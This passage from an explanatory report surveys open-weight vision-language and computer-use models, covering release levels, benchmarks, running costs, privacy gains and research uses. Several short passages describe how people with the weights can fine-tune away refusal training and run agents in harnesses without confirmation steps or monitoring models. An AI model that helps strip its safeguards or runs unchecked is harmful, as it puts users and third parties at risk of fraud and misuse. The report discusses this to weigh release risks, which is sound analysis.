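# Releasing powerful vision-language models as open weights: misuse, benefits and what release practice can prevent

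## Open weights, vision-language models and computer-use agents

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters as files that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the files and lets other people use the model only through a product or a programming interface. Developers have switched between the two since 2019, sometimes with successive versions of the same model, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about which is safer. Downloadable models can now interpret images, from photographs to scanned contracts, and some of them can operate a computer from screenshots. People can use both abilities for ordinary office work or for fraud.

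### What a download contains

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's software runs the network on large amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and a comparatively short program can run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. The files can be enormous. Muse Spark Open, which handles images as well as text, has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

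Anyone with the files can run the model on their own or rented machines, without an account and without leaving a trace of their requests on the developer's servers. They can also copy and share the files, and measure how the model's internal values change as it processes an input, which an ordinary programming interface does not allow. They can change the model's behaviour or skills by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. This avoids the expense of building a model from scratch. Meta expects people to do this. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the software support released with Muse Spark Open for further training, both on example answers and by reward. A hospital could use such tools to adapt a model to its own forms, and someone else could use them to train away the model's habit of declining harmful requests.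 Meta might not find out about either use.

### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale that separates hosted fine-tuning from plain use. The table combines the two scales.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | Example |
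|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted product | Use the model in an app or on a website | Weights, records of use, power to change or withdraw the model | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | The same, plus limits on each account | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Retrain a version on the developer's servers | The same, including the retrained weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
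| Gated download | Run and alter a copy after approval | Choice of first recipients, contract terms | Larger GPT-2 models for research partners, 2019 |
| Unrestricted download | Run, alter and pass on copies | Licence terms | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Also study and reuse the training data and code | Licence terms, if any | Ai2's MolmoWeb |

The largest step in the table is from hosted fine-tuning to the gated download. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, it stays on the developer's machines and the developer can switch it off, whereas an approved recipient of a download has the files. Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because the developer cannot see whether recipients share the files, though she still counts it as a barrier. As an example of how quickly a developer can lose control, she cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked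 12 days after Stability AI offered it through hosted access in 2022.

People often call any downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code under a licence with few conditions. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, which most developers do not release. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no available training code. There is still no agreement on which components an open-source model must include. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. It matters more to researchers, who need the data to check what a model learned from or to repeat its training.

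### How a model reads an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

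A vision-language model has to turn an image into vectors, the form in which its language model processes words. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Several layers of processing then add information from the rest of the picture to each vector. In the most common design, a connector merges the vectors of neighbouring patches and converts the results to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question.

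*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. Other designs keep more detail. In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) merge only two patches by two, so each token covers a square 28 pixels wide and the same image would yield 1,024 tokens. More tokens require more computation, but small print is harder for a model to read when too much of it has to fit into one vector.

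The language model then produces its answer one token at a time. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the tokens of the question and $y_0, \dots, y_n$ for those of the answer, the model computes

$$P(y_0, \dots, y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each piece of the answer therefore depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. The output contains only text.

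This procedure applies to many kinds of picture. Invoices, identity cards and screenshots are all grids of pixels in which the position of words matters. A number on an invoice can be recognised as the total because it is beside the word "total", a date on an identity card as a date of birth because of the label above it, and a grey rectangle on a screen as a button because of its shape and caption. A model that has learned to connect text with its position can handle all of these, and the question it is given determines what it is used for.

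The training data for MolmoWeb, a web agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in the US, illustrates the overlap. It included 2.2 million questions and answers about screenshots (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, *MolmoWeb*, 2026). Of these, 54% were about text and values on the page (such as prices), 26% were about what a user could do there, and 20% asked for summaries. Reading a price off a web page is much like reading one off an invoice. A developer would probably find it hard to publish a model that reads invoices well but reads identity cards badly.

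### How a model operates a computer

A computer-use agent is a vision-language model in a loop with software, called the harness, that shows it the screen and carries out its actions. The model outputs only text, which the harness turns into clicks and keystrokes. At each step, MolmoWeb's model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a record of up to ten previous actions, and the address and title of the current page. It returns a short written rationale and one action, such as a click, some typing or a scroll.

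Suppose an office worker wants to copy a supplier's invoice into an accounting form, and the two are open in separate browser tabs. The worker types the instruction, and the harness takes a screenshot of the invoice and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model outputs a note that the invoice is number 2041, for €1,240, and an action, switching to the other tab. The harness switches tabs and takes a new screenshot, which shows the empty form.

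The model outputs a click 62.5% of the way across the window and 40% of the way down. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel window, the harness converts this to the point (800, 288) and clicks there. The next screenshot shows a cursor in the invoice number field. The model outputs "2041", and the harness types it. The cycle repeats for each field. If the form rejects a date's format, the error message appears in the next screenshot and the model can output a correction. When a screenshot shows the completed entry, the model outputs a message that the task is done and the loop ends.

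Harnesses differ in what they pass to the model. MolmoWeb's model receives only the current screenshot, so once the form has replaced the invoice on the screen, the agent may have to switch back to find the next figure. The system in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) also uses earlier screenshots. Both work from what a person would see on the screen, so neither needs a special connection to the accounting program. Such an agent can therefore try any website or program with a visual interface, even one not designed for automation.

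The harness can also contain safeguards, but people who download a model's weights get only the safeguards trained into the model, and they can connect it to a harness with no checks. OpenAI trained its agent's model to refuse many harmful tasks and to ask the user for confirmation before steps such as submitting an order or sending an email. Operator, the service around the model, added a list of blocked websites, automated checks on users' requests, and a second model that paused the agent when suspicious content appeared on the screen. Ai2's public demonstration of MolmoWeb permits only certain websites and blocks password and credit card fields, but these guardrails are part of the demonstration and not of the model, according to The Decoder's *AI2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*.

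### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot make the model closed again afterwards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing their risks. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly produced the framework.

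Developers cannot recall open weights once copies have spread. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its files, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but any copies on private disks or other sites remain. Flaws in open models are also harder to fix. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw on its own servers, and every customer then uses the corrected version. The developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, and anyone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old one.

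Releasing weights also ends the developer's ability to monitor use. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that the hackers could have avoided this by running the models on their own hardware if the weights had been public. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models. But Tse and colleagues agree that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer observe how people use them or trace abuse to its source, and one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes open models.

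Releasing weights can still be justified even though it cannot be undone. Permanence also protects honest users, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw a downloaded copy that a business or laboratory relies on, as the provider of a closed model can. Waiting lets the developer decide later, but people who would have used the model go without its benefits in the meantime. Private weights might also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that security at some companies may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. Other developers may also build an equivalent model while the first one waits.

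### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

OpenAI ran into that last difficulty in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. Worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, it released the model in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues document in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI looked for misuse between releases and found little, but students elsewhere had meanwhile replicated the model, and one group published its version. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of the more capable GPT-3 and offered access through an API. Others continued to publish weights, and Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) lists Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion alongside GPT-2 as models whose weights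 came out in stages. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on the Llama series, withheld the weights of its new Muse Spark in April 2026 and offered only a private API preview to selected partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October, however, it published the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek moved faster with an experimental multimodal version of its V4-Flash model, which it offered through its API on 21 August 2026 and for download ten days later, according to IlSoftware.it's *DeepSeek V4 sorprende con la visione* (2026). In December Ai2 released a new family of vision-language models with weights, data and code, which Wiggers introduces in *Molmo 3* (2026). MolmoWeb also has a successor, a browser agent described in Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B*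 (2026).

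## What downloadable models can do with documents and screens, and what they cost to run

Downloadable models that can operate a screen come in two kinds. Small specialised agents, such as MolmoWeb and Microsoft's Fara1.5, have 4 billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, and their developers train them mainly to use a browser or a desktop. General models, such as Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also write code and answer questions. The best small agents now do short web tasks about as well as closed products from 2025. Work that takes a person an hour or more is much harder for both kinds.

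### Short tasks on the web

Two common tests, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, give an agent tasks on live websites. WebVoyager uses 15 popular sites, including Google Flights and GitHub, while Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks across 136 sites. Live pages change too often for a fixed answer key, so a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, based on the instruction, the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The Online-Mind2Web judge is more thorough because it first lists the task's requirements and picks out the relevant screenshots. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

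| Model | Weights | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb, 8 billion parameters | Open | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Fara1.5, 4 billion | Open | 80.8 | 57.3 |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion | Open | 86.6 | 63.4 |
| Fara1.5, 27 billion | Open | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI's Operator (2025) | Closed | 87.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in Microsoft's harness (2026) | Closed | 93.4 | 83.4 |

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Fara-1.5*. They tested their own models and GPT-5.4, and took the other scores from developers and leaderboards. The largest Fara1.5 model scores higher than Operator, but Operator was more than a year old by then. GPT-5.4, a closed model of about the same age as Fara1.5, scores 11 points higher on the harder test.

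Small differences between the scores mean little because the harness affects them so much. Gupta and colleagues list a preview version of OpenAI's computer-use model at 70.9% on WebVoyager, 16 points below the figure for Operator. Both teams also ran their agents through a hosted browser service that reduces blocking by websites, and repeated some attempts that failed for technical reasons. Someone running the same agent at home would probably get stuck more often.

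The small agents are weaker on less common tasks. WebTailBench, Microsoft's own test of such tasks, scores both the intermediate steps and the final result. The largest Fara1.5 took the correct steps in 72.9% of tasks but reached the correct result in 40.2%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-5.4.

All the open models in the table take screenshots as input, and anyone can download them. MolmoWeb has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder. Microsoft put Fara1.5 on Hugging Face under the similarly permissive MIT licence on 22 July 2026, according to the team's web page (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara1.5*).

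Nearly every web task involves reading, and reading errors cause some of the failures. Gupta and colleagues saw MolmoWeb misread small text and fail on complex questions about long passages. A Gemini agent that received the page's text directly, instead of reading it from pixels, scored 7 points higher than MolmoWeb on WebVoyager, although Gemini is probably also a much larger model.

Fara1.5 is also less accurate on fine detail. Its largest version located a described button or field in 94.4% of ordinary screenshots but only 58.6% of high-resolution screenshots of professional software. When Awadallah and colleagues had the model choose a region and then search an enlarged crop of it, accuracy on the professional software rose to 66.8%. Dense contracts and scanned tables probably pose the same difficulty, and enlarging one part at a time should help there too.

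### Longer work on a desktop

OSWorld tests agents on a whole desktop with several programs. The original tasks take about 30 actions each and are scored pass or fail. By May 2026 the best open models had almost caught up with closed ones on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a score tracker, lists GPT-5.4 at 75%, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%. Even Alibaba's small open agent, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, reached 52.3%.

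The same models were much further apart on another desktop test. In Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer*, GPT-5.4 completes 68.3% of tasks, Kimi K2.6 58.8% and GUI-Owl only 5.7%. GUI-Owl's developers may have trained it on tasks that resemble OSWorld, or the agent may perform poorly on unfamiliar software. Either way, a small agent's high score on one familiar test is weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere.

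The tasks in OSWorld's successor are about ten times as long as the original's. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) describes 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. The agents work in desktop programs and on 31 copies of websites that the testers can reset, so every run starts from the same state. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, checked mostly by fixed programs rather than an AI judge. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* distinguishes the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint from the average share of checkpoints passed. The table gives both as percentages.

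| Model | Weights | Whole tasks | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 44.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Open since October | 15.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 4.6 | 22.1 |

Most of these scores come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test. It has two scores for Claude Opus 5 at the same listed settings, 44.3% and 31.4%, so a difference of a few points between models may be noise. Kimi K3's score comes from the *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) by Yutori, which compiles results announced by developers and sells a competing agent.

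Muse Spark 1.2's score is the closest available estimate for Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which may have changed its score slightly. The model accepts images, documents and audio, and PyTorch reports that Meta trained it to operate desktops, phones and browsers.

Kimi K3's result implies that it can read a screen. Moonshot AI announced that it would release the weights at the end of July 2026, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* counts it among open-weight models. It is less clear whether people can download Qwen 4, Alibaba's newest Qwen model. Snorkel AI lists it at 46.7% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5%. If Qwen 4's weights were public, that score would nearly close the gap between open-weight and closed models, but Snorkel AI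 does not mark which models are downloadable.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified but passed only about half as many checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0. The length of the tasks may explain part of this. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, then

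$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

If each step of a 20-step task has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole task is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Raising the success rate per step to 98% nearly doubles that chance, to 67%.

The effect is larger over the 318 calls of an average OSWorld 2.0 task. An agent that gets each call right 98% of the time would finish about one task in 600. At 99.5% it would finish 20% of tasks, and at 99.9% it would finish 73%. As a rule of thumb, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can complete with the same chance of success.

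Real steps are not independent, and some mistakes do no lasting harm. An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, so its success rate may be higher than the formula predicts. Other mistakes make the next step more likely to fail. MolmoWeb sometimes keeps clicking the same spot after a click fails. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened when the model always chose its most probable output. Adding some randomness raised MolmoWeb's WebVoyager score from 61.4% to 68.5%. On OSWorld 2.0, agents also lose track of earlier work and repeat it, or follow an outdated plan.

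Results from repeated attempts provide a check on the assumption. MolmoWeb completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had that same independent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 99.8% of tasks, but the measured figure was 94.7%. On Online-Mind2Web, the same calculation gives 82%, and the measured figure was 60.5%. Some tasks evidently contain a step that the agent fails almost every time, so retrying them helps little.

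Even so, models clearly succeed more often with four attempts than with one, and someone who runs an open model can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. But the higher success rates depend on a judge to pick out the successful attempt. They also apply better to searches than to payments or messages, where a failed attempt may already have had consequences.

### How many months open models trail closed ones

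Researchers measure the gap in months by finding an earlier closed model with results similar to the open model's and counting the time between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

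The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it ran fewer of these tests and cannot tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

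This narrow gap may widen. AISI saw unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, and warns that it cannot predict from the study whether open models will make similar ones. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 on cyber tests by AISI and its US counterpart but remained far behind the leading American models.

AISI also warns against applying its estimate to other skills. The OSWorld 2.0 scores allow a rough separate estimate for operating computers. Muse Spark 1.2 scored close to GPT-5.5, completing slightly more whole tasks but passing slightly fewer checkpoints. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and Meta published Muse Spark's weights in October, so the gap was about six months. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GPT-5.5, and if Moonshot AI kept to its announced release date, the gap for Kimi K3 was less than four months. Both estimates rest on a single test, and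 a developer's choice of settings could shift them.

### Teaching an existing model to use a screen

Awadallah and colleagues made Fara1.5 by fine-tuning Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight vision-language models from Alibaba, on recorded examples of computer use.

They generated the examples automatically. One language model invented tasks for real websites. GPT-5.4 attempted them in a browser, while another model played the user and answered GPT-5.4's questions. Automated checks kept only attempts that were correct and efficient and stopped for the user's approval where necessary.

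Live sites are unsuitable places to practise making purchases or sending emails, so the team also built six working imitations of services such as email and calendars. A coding agent wrote each one, typically over three to five rounds of human feedback. On new tasks in these imitations, the 9-billion-parameter Fara1.5 succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, which was trained only on public websites.

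By May 2026 the team had collected about 1.57 million steps. During training, the model received the instruction, the history so far and up to three recent screenshots, and learned to reproduce GPT-5.4's next thought and action. Only 0.1% of the training material consisted of examples of refusing harmful requests or following instructions.

The final training run for the 9-billion-parameter model took about four days on 32 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, or roughly 3,100 chip-hours. The run for the 27-billion-parameter model took about five days on 64 chips, or 7,700 chip-hours, though the model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Fara1.5 27B*, gives six days. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $15,000 and $38,000.

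The training examples probably cost more than the computing. Microsoft's previous system produced checked examples for about $1 each, and the first Fara model used 145,000 of them. These prices exclude salaries and failed experiments. The team chose Qwen3.5 partly because it could already operate a screen to some extent. Fara1.5 therefore shows how cheaply a developer can improve this skill in a capable open model, but not how cheaply one could add it to a model that lacks it.

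Ai2 has published MolmoWeb's training data, so other developers can avoid much of the cost of producing their own examples. Ai2 fine-tuned its existing Molmo2 model on 64 H100 chips, an earlier NVIDIA generation, using recordings of people and of automated agents. When trained on a tenth of an early version of the data, the model scored 63.2% on WebVoyager, against 68.5% with all of it. Automated recordings also worked better than human ones. The model scored 53% after training on 2,700 automated recordings, against 35.4% after training on the same number of human recordings made from the same instructions. Gupta and colleagues suspect that people explore and take detours, which makes their recordings harder to imitate.

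### Hardware and running costs

Running a model mainly requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes and one with 27 billion takes 54. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to use fewer bits each, can cut this to about a quarter. A 4-billion-parameter agent then needs around 2 gigabytes for its weights, plus working memory for screenshots and history, and fits on an ordinary laptop.

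The French firm H Company designs its Holo agents with this in mind. Its *Holo3.1* models start at 0.8 billion parameters, and the company reports that the compressed versions lose little or no performance. The 35-billion-parameter version runs on a recent Mac with 36 gigabytes of memory. H Company says that Holo4, the successor to Holo3.1, is also downloadable, in versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The firm's best-known result, a score of 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified reported in *Holo3* (2026), came from a 122-billion-parameter model that is not among these downloads.

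The largest Fara1.5 needs about 60 gigabytes uncompressed. Spheron, which rents out computing power, offers a single suitable chip for $1.48 an hour.

Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion weights that would fill 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Meta runs it on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is only possible if each weight takes fewer bits. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster. At one byte per weight, a Mac that reads 1.2 terabytes a second could read those 42 billion weights about 29 times a second, which would limit output to about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. People without such machines can pay one of several hosting companies to run the model.

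Open models are usually cheaper per run. AISI estimated that one long network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. The saving shrinks when the cheaper model fails more often. On OSWorld 2.0, Snorkel AI's cost estimates come to $35.80 per task for Claude Opus 4.7 and $6.60 for Kimi K2.6. Dividing these by the share of tasks each model finished gives about $258 and $143 per completed task.

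## What users and researchers gain from having the weights

### Keeping the screen private

When a computer-use agent runs on a hosted model, every screenshot goes to the provider's servers, including parts of the display unrelated to the task. An office worker who asks an agent to copy one invoice may also upload the names of other clients, the titles of open files and a colleague's message that pops up.

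In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a provider could learn from such screenshots. They invented 50 phone users, gave each one 25 kinds of personal detail, and planted 2,960 pieces of private information in recordings of agents at work in 16 apps. The best vision-language model extracted 82.5% of the details visible on the screen. Models also combined weaker clues, such as app icons and order records, into a profile of the user, with a success rate of about 70%. The study is not evidence that any provider does this, but some hosted services keep requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, so they may still have the screenshots after the task ends.

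Users who run a model locally can keep their screenshots on their own computers. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, names health care and finance as industries where this could matter.

Running a model locally avoids sending screenshots to a company that hosts it, but others may still receive them. Malicious software on the computer can copy the screen whichever model is in use. A poorly designed harness might save screenshots to an unprotected folder, back them up to a cloud service or send them to a second, hosted model for checking. Microsoft and Ai2 tested their small agents through a hosted browser service, and anyone who uses the same setup exposes every page to the company that runs the browser. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI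 Foundation argues that businesses must secure the whole system they deploy, whether its model is open or closed.

People who want a stronger hosted model can hide parts of the screen before uploading it. When Cen and colleagues masked sensitive items that the task did not require, profiling succeeded up to 58% less often and the agent's performance fell by about 8%. *CAPED* (2026) describes a similar filter that runs on the phone. In a set of 28 tasks, it greatly reduced leaks of planted information but also somewhat reduced usefulness. Masking cannot protect sensitive information that the task requires, such as the diagnosis an agent needs to fill in a medical form. Simple filters can also miss private information. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a tool that removes names and numbers from text but cannot handle private information in pictures or layout.

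### Accuracy and cost on documents

Fine-tuning can make a small open model better than a large general one at a narrow kind of paperwork. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had models extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic cheques. They fine-tuned the open models on 2,998 other cheques and used the closed models without fine-tuning. The team works for John Hancock, an insurer that would use such a system rather than sell one. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a value or reports a wrong one.

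| Model | F1 | Cheques with all four fields correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.985 | 88.9 |
| The same model without fine-tuning | 0.921 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.909 | 45.4 |
| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.906 | 46.7 |

Dates caused most of the difference. The closed models tended to return every string on the cheque that looked like a date, and better instructions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates by only about two percentage points. Fine-tuning, which took 6 to 14 hours on a single chip, trained Qwen to copy the right date.

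This is good evidence for fine-tuning but weaker evidence for open weights, because nobody fine-tuned the closed models, which also date from 2025. Hosted fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap. The skill was also narrow. On 400 Indian-style cheques, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen's score fell from 0.983 to 0.593. All its training cheques were from 2024, and it gave "06/05/2024" as the date on all 400.

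Whether a self-hosted model saves money depends on volume. Patel and colleagues compared the fine-tuned SmolVLM2 with a hosted pipeline of about the same accuracy, which combined text recognition with GPT-4.1. They assumed that SmolVLM2 would cost $15,000 to develop and $734 a month for a rented chip, while the hosted pipeline would cost $8,000 to develop and $0.003 per document. Over a year, the two cost the same at a monthly volume of

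$$V = \frac{(15{,}000 - 8{,}000) + 12 \times 734}{12 \times 0.003} \approx 439{,}000 \text{ documents}.$$

At 100,000 documents a month, the hosted pipeline costs about half as much, $11,600 a year against $23,800. Another $1,000 a month for maintenance would raise the break-even point to about 770,000 documents a month.

Open models have a clearer cost advantage for very large archives. *olmOCR* (2025), which presents an open document reader, estimated that GPT-4o would cost $6,240 per million pages in batch mode, over 32 times as much as its own model. Hosted prices have since fallen. *DharmaOCR* (2026) lists Mistral's hosted OCR 3 at $2,000 per million pages in March 2026, still about ten times the cost *olmOCR* gave for its own model the year before.

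### Savings and adoption in companies

Revolut, a digital bank with about 2,000 engineers, says it cut the cost of running AI for coding by about 90% in less than a year. It replaced Claude as the default with GLM, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on 56 NVIDIA B200 chips, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. The 90% figure comes from the bank's own head of AI infrastructure and leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs, according to an outside analysis cited in Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*. Revolut also reports that engineers write code 60% faster, but it lifted their usage limits at the same time and did not separate the effects of the two changes, as Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out.

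The Revolut case provides little evidence about work with documents and screens, because the company's GLM model handles only text. Digitalic reports that Revolut still sends requests involving images or interfaces to frontier models.

*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the research institute imec, suggests that savings of this size are not typical. In its test, GLM-5.2 solved 63.3% of 64 coding tasks and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%. Running all the tasks cost $71 with GLM-5.2 on rented chips, $92 through its developer's API and $98 with Opus. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the API was cheaper than renting chips, at $2.13 against $7.19. A company that bought the chips would have to keep them busy 89% of the time to match the API's price, and imec cites typical use of 15 to 22% for internal developer tools. It advises buying hardware for control, privacy and speed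 of response, and not for cost alone.

Many users of open models therefore never download them. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* reports figures that the consulting firm Capgemini published in November 2026. Open-weight models handled 72% of September's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosted models, but accounted for 27% of spending. If traffic means tokens, those shares imply that open-weight tokens were about 86% cheaper than others, close to Capgemini's own average of 87%. These customers pay less but still send their documents to someone else's servers.

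Capgemini also surveyed 500 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Nearly 60% planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, though half would keep closed ones for complex work. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reported in June 2025 that three-quarters of executives in an earlier Capgemini survey preferred proprietary models. Opinion has probably shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, and Capgemini earns money by helping companies install AI. Download counts would be a poor substitute for surveys, because a company can run one download on thousands of machines, and automated tests download the same files repeatedly.

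### Research that needs the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal parts. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues did this in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) with CLIP, an open vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP does not produce text answers, but many models that produce them use its image encoder or a similar one.

The team examined the encoder's attention heads, the parts that move information between patches of the picture. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weights $W$ into simple pieces:

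$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each piece detects one pattern, $v_i$, in its input and adds another, $u_i$, to the output with strength $\sigma_i$. Gentile and colleagues matched the pieces to concepts that people can name. By strengthening or weakening these concepts directly, they improved the model's performance on some tasks without retraining it. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly CLIP uses concepts it already has, and adds few new ones. If larger models behave the same way, fine-tuning with little compute mainly brings out what a model learned earlier, for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. *LatentLens* (2026) extends this kind of work to language models and reports interpretable visual tokens in them.

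Weights also let researchers measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have carried out a harmful request, so they fine-tune a copy to comply and then measure its skill. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open weights with the discovery that refusal training is shallow and easy to bypass. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could permit such experiments, but it would have to exempt researchers from the rules that stop other customers from doing the same thing.

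Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. Patel and colleagues tested dated versions of GPT-5 and Claude. Once the companies retire those versions, outsiders won't be able to repeat the tests on them, but the Qwen files will still work.

### Local needs and independence

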